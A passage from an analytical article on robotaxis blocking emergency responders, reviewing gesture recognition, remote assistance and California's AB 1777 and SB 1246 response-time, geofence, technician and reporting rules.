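The car would have to recognise the gesture, determine whether the person has the authority to give it, plan a movement and check that the movement is safe. Research on the recognition step is promising. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that read traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97 per cent of the time and took about 0.625 seconds. The fire and police crews at Sixth and Guadalupe spent several minutes waving at cars, so cars that respond to gestures could save a lot of time.

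That accuracy comes from controlled tests with a fixed set of standard gestures. Nobody yet knows how well such systems work in smoke, in bad weather or when an officer is partly hidden. At 97 per cent accuracy, a car that read ten signals in a row would misread at least one about a quarter of the time, assuming the errors were independent. An officer can repeat a signal that the car ignores, but repeating it is too late if the car has misread the signal and already driven over a hose.

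Spoken instructions are at an earlier stage. Researchers have built datasets, including Talk2Car and doScenes, that pair commands such as "pull over at the curb" with driving scenes, and models trained on them can find the object a person means or plan a path. Tandon and colleagues caution that this work used simulated or constrained settings, and that real commands can be incomplete or contradictory. For example, a police officer and a fire captain may want the same car in different places.

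They also want the car to estimate separately how confident it is that it has read the gesture correctly and that the person making it has the authority to do so. Hogan raises the same problem, asking what happens if the person waving a car through a red light isn't a police officer. The answer could depend on what the person is asking for, since crossing a red light at a stranger's request is much riskier than creeping to the kerb.

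Some commercial robotaxis already respond to traffic officers' gestures, but the November recall shows that they don't always do so. A draft standard, IEEE P3474, proposes test scenarios and measures for whether a vehicle behaves as people expect. It addresses situations such as ambiguous right of way, but the same approach could test how many times someone must wave before a car leaves a fire station's driveway.

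### Reaching a person sooner

If a driverless car hasn't asked for help, an emergency responder has to request it, and California now regulates that step. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the department's adoption of new rules on 28 April. The rules incorporate AB 1777, a 2024 state law, and their emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

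Companies must run a telephone line for responders, at no cost to public agencies, whenever one of their driverless vehicles is on a public road. Each vehicle must also carry a two-way voice device that connects someone standing nearby to a remote operator. Heavy commercial trucks are exempt from the voice device requirement, although a stopped truck is harder to get around than a taxi.

The text of the law, which FindLaw reproduces, also requires the operator who answers to be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. That should prevent a company from staffing the line with people who can only take messages. The law doesn't require a specialist team like Waymo's Event Response Team, whose members know how to talk to a fire crew.

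The rules also expand the guide that each company must write for responders. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, the guide must explain how to remove the car from the active part of the road and how to tell whether anyone is inside. The legislators' briefing also lists instructions for telling whether the car is in automated mode and for disconnecting its electrical power. If he had read it beforehand, such a guide might have helped the deputy in Dallas, who began by giving the car orders and grabbing the wheel.

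Waymo had a hotline before the law required one, so the main change is the deadline for answering. The earlier waits in San Francisco and Austin were long enough that answering times could improve a lot. The law doesn't require companies to publish their answering times, so a before-and-after comparison will probably depend on cities keeping their own call logs.

### Getting the car to move

A fast answer achieves little if the operator can't move the car. Waymo's tool for moving a car out of a live lane at 2 mph is for use only on high-speed roads, and it is of even less use now that the company has withdrawn from interstates. Tesla allows low-speed remote driving on ordinary streets but has published no times for it. California's new rules permit remote driving if the company tells the DMV which tasks its remote drivers may perform and in what circumstances.

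Manual takeover depends less on the network. If a car has an override system, AB 1777 requires the company to give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. The clause doesn't mention ambulance crews. A paramedic who isn't also a firefighter would have to ask the operator for permission to move the car, even though paramedics are the most likely to be stuck behind it with a patient.

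No company has published a timed trial of its takeover procedure. The nearest thing to data is the video of the Austin and Dallas encounters. A company could run a trial cheaply by timing officers who have never seen the car as they move it out of a lane, then changing the procedure and repeating the test with a different group.

None of this helps with a car that has no steering wheel or pedals, such as Tesla's Cybercab. SB 1246, a California law that the governor signed on 30 September 2026, covers commercial vehicles of this type. An earlier version would have required a manual override that let responders steer and brake, according to a summary in *SB 1246* (2026) on GovBuddy, a legislation tracker that also reproduces the final text. The final version lets a company build cars without manual controls if its remote staff can put the car in neutral so that an official can move it, make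 it move as the official directs, or switch it off and keep it still.

Read literally, the word "or" might let a company comply even if its staff could only switch the car off. A car switched off in front of a fire engine would still be in the way, but the law then requires the company to send a technician or a tow truck at once.

Putting the car in neutral also has limits. A car without a steering wheel rolls wherever its front wheels point. If it has stopped halfway through a U-turn, as on Nueces Street, two firefighters pushing it would send it in an arc unless a remote operator could straighten the wheels first. On a hill, someone would need to control the brakes. These problems look solvable, but they should be worked out with a real car and a real crew before anyone relies on neutral.

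### Keeping the fleet away

A geofence can prevent a blockage before any of these stages begin by keeping cars off the street. AB 1777 lets an emergency official send a company a message identifying a place by its address, junction or coordinates. The company then has two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area". The official must also specify in the message how long the closure should last, and can extend it.

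Two minutes would be a great improvement on the half hour that Austin officials described after the shooting. However, a car doing 20 mph can still travel just over a kilometre in that time, more than three times the radius of the zone Austin expects. Some cars will therefore reach the scene before the instruction goes out, particularly if dispatchers need several minutes to work out what is happening.

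The size of the area to close could also cause trouble, because the law describes ways to identify a location but sets no minimum area. If a dispatcher sends only an address, the company may have to guess how many streets to close. In Austin, the city and Waymo had very different ideas about how many were needed.

Cars already inside the zone are harder to deal with, because leaving may mean driving past the fire or joining a line of cars trying to get out. During the blackout, San Francisco had twice told companies to avoid the area by the time the Waymo blocked Grant Avenue. The published record doesn't show whether the car failed to act on the messages, entered before they arrived or couldn't get out, and each problem would need a different remedy.

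A city agency that wants to send these messages also has to give notice well before an emergency such as a large fire. After receiving notice, a company has 30 business days, about six weeks, to provide the information the agency needs to send them.

### What each limit measures

The table sets out the Californian limits. SB 1246 takes effect on 1 July 2028, so its provisions had no legal force in 2026.

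| Limit | Clock starts | Clock stops | How the road could stay blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds, telephone line (AB 1777) | Responder calls | Operator picks up | Operator puts the caller on hold or can't move the car |
| 30 seconds, voice device (AB 1777) | Responder makes a request at the car | Responder reaches an operator | Operator needs minutes to understand the scene |
| 2 minutes, geofence (AB 1777) | Company receives the message | Company instructs its fleet | Cars already inside can't leave |
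| 2 minutes, acknowledgement (SB 1246) | Company receives the message | Company confirms receipt | No car has to move |
| "Immediately", technician (SB 1246) | Company learns of the obstruction or receives a request | Company sends a technician | Technician is stuck in traffic |
| 30 minutes, fine (SB 1246) | Official requests a technician | Car stops interfering | Time before the request doesn't count |

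The limits in force since July 2026 cover how quickly a responder can reach an operator and how quickly the company first reacts to a geofence message. They do not limit how long the ADS takes to recognise a problem, how long an operator takes to understand the scene and decide, or how long the car takes to move. Of the six limits, only the 30-minute fine depends on when the road is clear.

The telephone rule also requires the operator to have "situational awareness" of all the company's vehicles on public roads, but the law doesn't define the phrase. A map on a screen would be enough if it means knowing where every car is. No operator could meet the psychologists' definition for a fleet of thousands, since people need several seconds to take in a single street. A company can reasonably choose the easier reading, and the operator will then start looking at the scene only after picking up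 the telephone.

The 30-minute limit also starts late, when the crew asks for a technician. Suppose that, after SB 1246 takes effect, a car blocks a fire engine at noon. The crew waves at it for two minutes and then calls the hotline, and an operator picks up 30 seconds later. The operator tries to move the car for five minutes before the crew asks for a technician. A tow truck clears the street at 12:37. The company has met the answering limit, and it owes no fine for the obstruction because only 29 and a half minutes have passed since the request. It could still owe up to $5,000 if it failed to send someone as soon as it learned that the car was in the way.

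Under the same rule, a car that held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, as one did in the blackout, would not incur the obstruction fine if nobody asked for a technician in the first ten minutes. The episodes on Nueces Street and in Dallas would fall well short of the threshold. Crews can protect themselves by asking for a technician at the start of every call, but under the law they are expected to ask after deciding that the remote operator can't reasonably deal with the problem.

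### What SB 1246 adds in 2028

Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, argues on behalf of California's cities that companies have had no legal duty to help at the scene when their cars break down or obstruct traffic. From July 2028, SB 1246 will require them to send a local incident technician with the authority and ability to drive the car away or tow it. By the same date, the DMV must adopt guidelines on how quickly technicians should arrive that account for factors such as location, traffic and local fleet size.

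*No Driver, No Oversight?*, an early announcement from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Dave Cortese, promised responders an on-site contact within 10 minutes. The final law contains no such number. A guideline that adjusts for rural roads and traffic is more realistic than one figure for the whole state, but much depends on how the DMV writes it.

For the waiting stage, the law requires a company to have enough staff for its remote operators to respond "immediately" to every call or incident for which someone requests their support. Taken literally, this is impossible in a large burst of requests, since answering 1,600 at once takes 1,600 people. The related duty on communications is easier to meet because a company needs capacity only for the largest number of simultaneous sessions it identifies in its own planning, which will be small if it plans for a small emergency. The staffing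 duty doesn't apply when a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control, such as one an earthquake might cause, cuts the cars' connection.

The law also requires remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a licence that is valid in California. According to its opening findings, people "providing remote input" should also be in the country because of latency, but the binding section covers only remote drivers. Waymo describes its agents in the Philippines as giving advice rather than driving, so the rule wouldn't affect them if that description is accurate. California's present rules require both remote drivers and advisers to hold a valid licence, and the DMV has told legislators that a foreign licence counts. The overseas link adds little delay to a remote assistance session, so limiting the rule to remote drivers probably didn't worsen response times.

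City attorneys and county counsel can seek civil penalties of up to $5,000 for each breach of the technician rules and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency beyond the 30-minute limit. San Francisco's fire department recorded three incidents in which Waymos hindered its crews during the blackout. Even if all three had passed the limit, the obstruction fines would have totaled at most $30,000. Courts may also consider circumstances beyond the company's control.

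Restrictions on a company's permit are likely to matter more. The DMV used to be able only to suspend or revoke a permit, or do nothing. It can now reduce a fleet in a particular area, limit the roads or hours in which it operates, or require a person in the car. The freeway ban was one such restriction, and Waymo's recall followed within the month. The timing doesn't prove that the ban caused the recall, but losing the freeways costs a taxi company far more than $10,000. A police officer's "notice of noncompliance" for a traffic violation is weaker, because it carries no set penalty and, according to the legislators' briefing, it is unclear what the DMV would do with one.

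### What companies must report

California's rules could eventually supply some of the missing measurements. Companies no longer have to report disengagements, the statistic the published staffing estimates relied on. They must instead report each "vehicle immobilization", including how many minutes the car stood before a person drove it, what the company tried first and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle.

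The definition covers a stop in an active lane only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, either in person or remotely. A car that sits in front of an ambulance for 20 minutes and then moves off on an agent's advice doesn't count. In the blackout, at most about 4 per cent of the stops in Waymo's log would have qualified, because in the rest the car eventually drove on by itself.

From 2028, SB 1246 will also require companies to keep records of technicians' response times and how technicians handled obstructions, emergencies and responders' requests. Companies must send these records to the DMV every quarter, and the DMV must publish summary statistics for each company. Those statistics will be far more useful if they include the longest delays as well as averages.

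### Texas and the federal government

Texas, where several of the best-documented emergencies took place, has also tightened its rules. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new requirements for licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. A response plan can help a crew work out what to do faster, but it is not a time limit, so a company with an excellent plan could still leave a deputy waiting beside a car whose software had stopped responding.

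NHTSA sent its letter of 8 July 2026 to developers across the country. *NHTSA Calls Out Autonomous Cars For Interfering With First Responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the agency demanded a solution to what it called a pattern of interference. The agency described the problem as a "functional insufficiency", a term engineers use for a system that falls short even when nothing in it has broken. This description places responsibility on the vehicle's design and makes it harder for a company to answer with more responder training.

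The letter therefore draws attention to the recognition and execution stages, which California's time limits don't cover. It is less useful for clearing a particular street, because its demand for a solution has no time limit. No company's reply appears to be public. Waymo's November recall over junctions where traffic is directed by hand addresses part of the complaint, but it isn't clear whether the letter prompted it.

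### Objections and the industry's answers

Tesla restricts speed to address the usual argument against remote driving, that delay in the data link makes it dangerous. Simple arithmetic supports a stricter limit. With a round-trip delay of 300 milliseconds, a car travels about 27 centimetres at 2 mph before the operator can react, compared with 1.3 metres at 10 mph. Moving 10 metres out of an ambulance's way takes about 11 seconds at 2 mph and just over 2 seconds at 10 mph. The extra nine seconds is a modest delay compared with waiting a minute or more for an officer to take the wheel.

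However, driving slowly doesn't make up for a poor view. A remotely assisted Tesla hit a hidden tree stump in Houston at 2 mph, and at an emergency scene the hidden object could be a person's leg. Waymo avoids this risk by not letting its staff drive cars remotely, and accepts longer blockages when their advice fails. There is a case for letting operators move cars very slowly on city streets if a responder beside the car can see what the cameras miss and tell the operator to stop.

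Easier manual access could also let thieves and pranksters switch a taxi to manual driving. In 2023, activists immobilised some driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods. Waymo's practice in Dallas was to ask for the deputy's agency and badge number before unlocking the car. This is sensible, but it makes the takeover depend on an available operator and a working connection. Giving agencies their own codes or keys in advance would remove that dependence, but someone could lose or copy one.

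Technicians may arrive too late. The blockage on Nueces Street lasted under three minutes, so even the 10-minute response that Cortese first proposed would not have helped. In San Francisco on 4 July 2026, tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic as the cars they were sent to collect. Technicians are more useful in long breakdowns, such as when a car is trapped by a charged fire hose, and they spare police officers from doing a company's roadside work.

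The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June, doubted that the bill's rules on who could be a technician would help. Technicians had to be employed by the company or supplied by a contractor with at least 50 technicians. The committee pointed out that if the nearest such technician were half an hour away, a small local tow firm might be the better choice. The final law allows for tow operators that already have agreements with the police or other public agencies, which addresses much of this concern.

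The committee also worried that companies would flood dispatchers with notices about minor faults, since the draft treated any event that could affect "multiple" vehicles, even just two, as a fleetwide emergency. The final definition requires a fault that disables, or is likely to disable, a substantial number of cars in one area.

Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, criticised an earlier version of the bill in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* for requiring at least one remote operator for every three vehicles. It argued that this ratio does not account for how often cars ask for help, and that remote drivers and assistants do very different work. The criticism is right for an ordinary day, since the rule would have required 1,000 agents on duty instead of 70 for Waymo's fleet of February 2026, and only 25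 were busy at normal times in the illustrative centre.

The staffing ratio looks much better when many requests arrive at once. A thousand agents could answer 1,600 simultaneous requests in a minute, while 70 agents needed eleven and a half minutes. The legislature dropped the ratio, and few companies would pay hundreds of people to sit idle in case of a rare disaster. But the final wording lets each company decide what "immediately" means when all its cars need help at once. A limit on the longest wait in a simulated blackout would let companies choose between hiring more agents and using software that requests help less often. Regulators could then see whether either approach had worked before the next real blackout.
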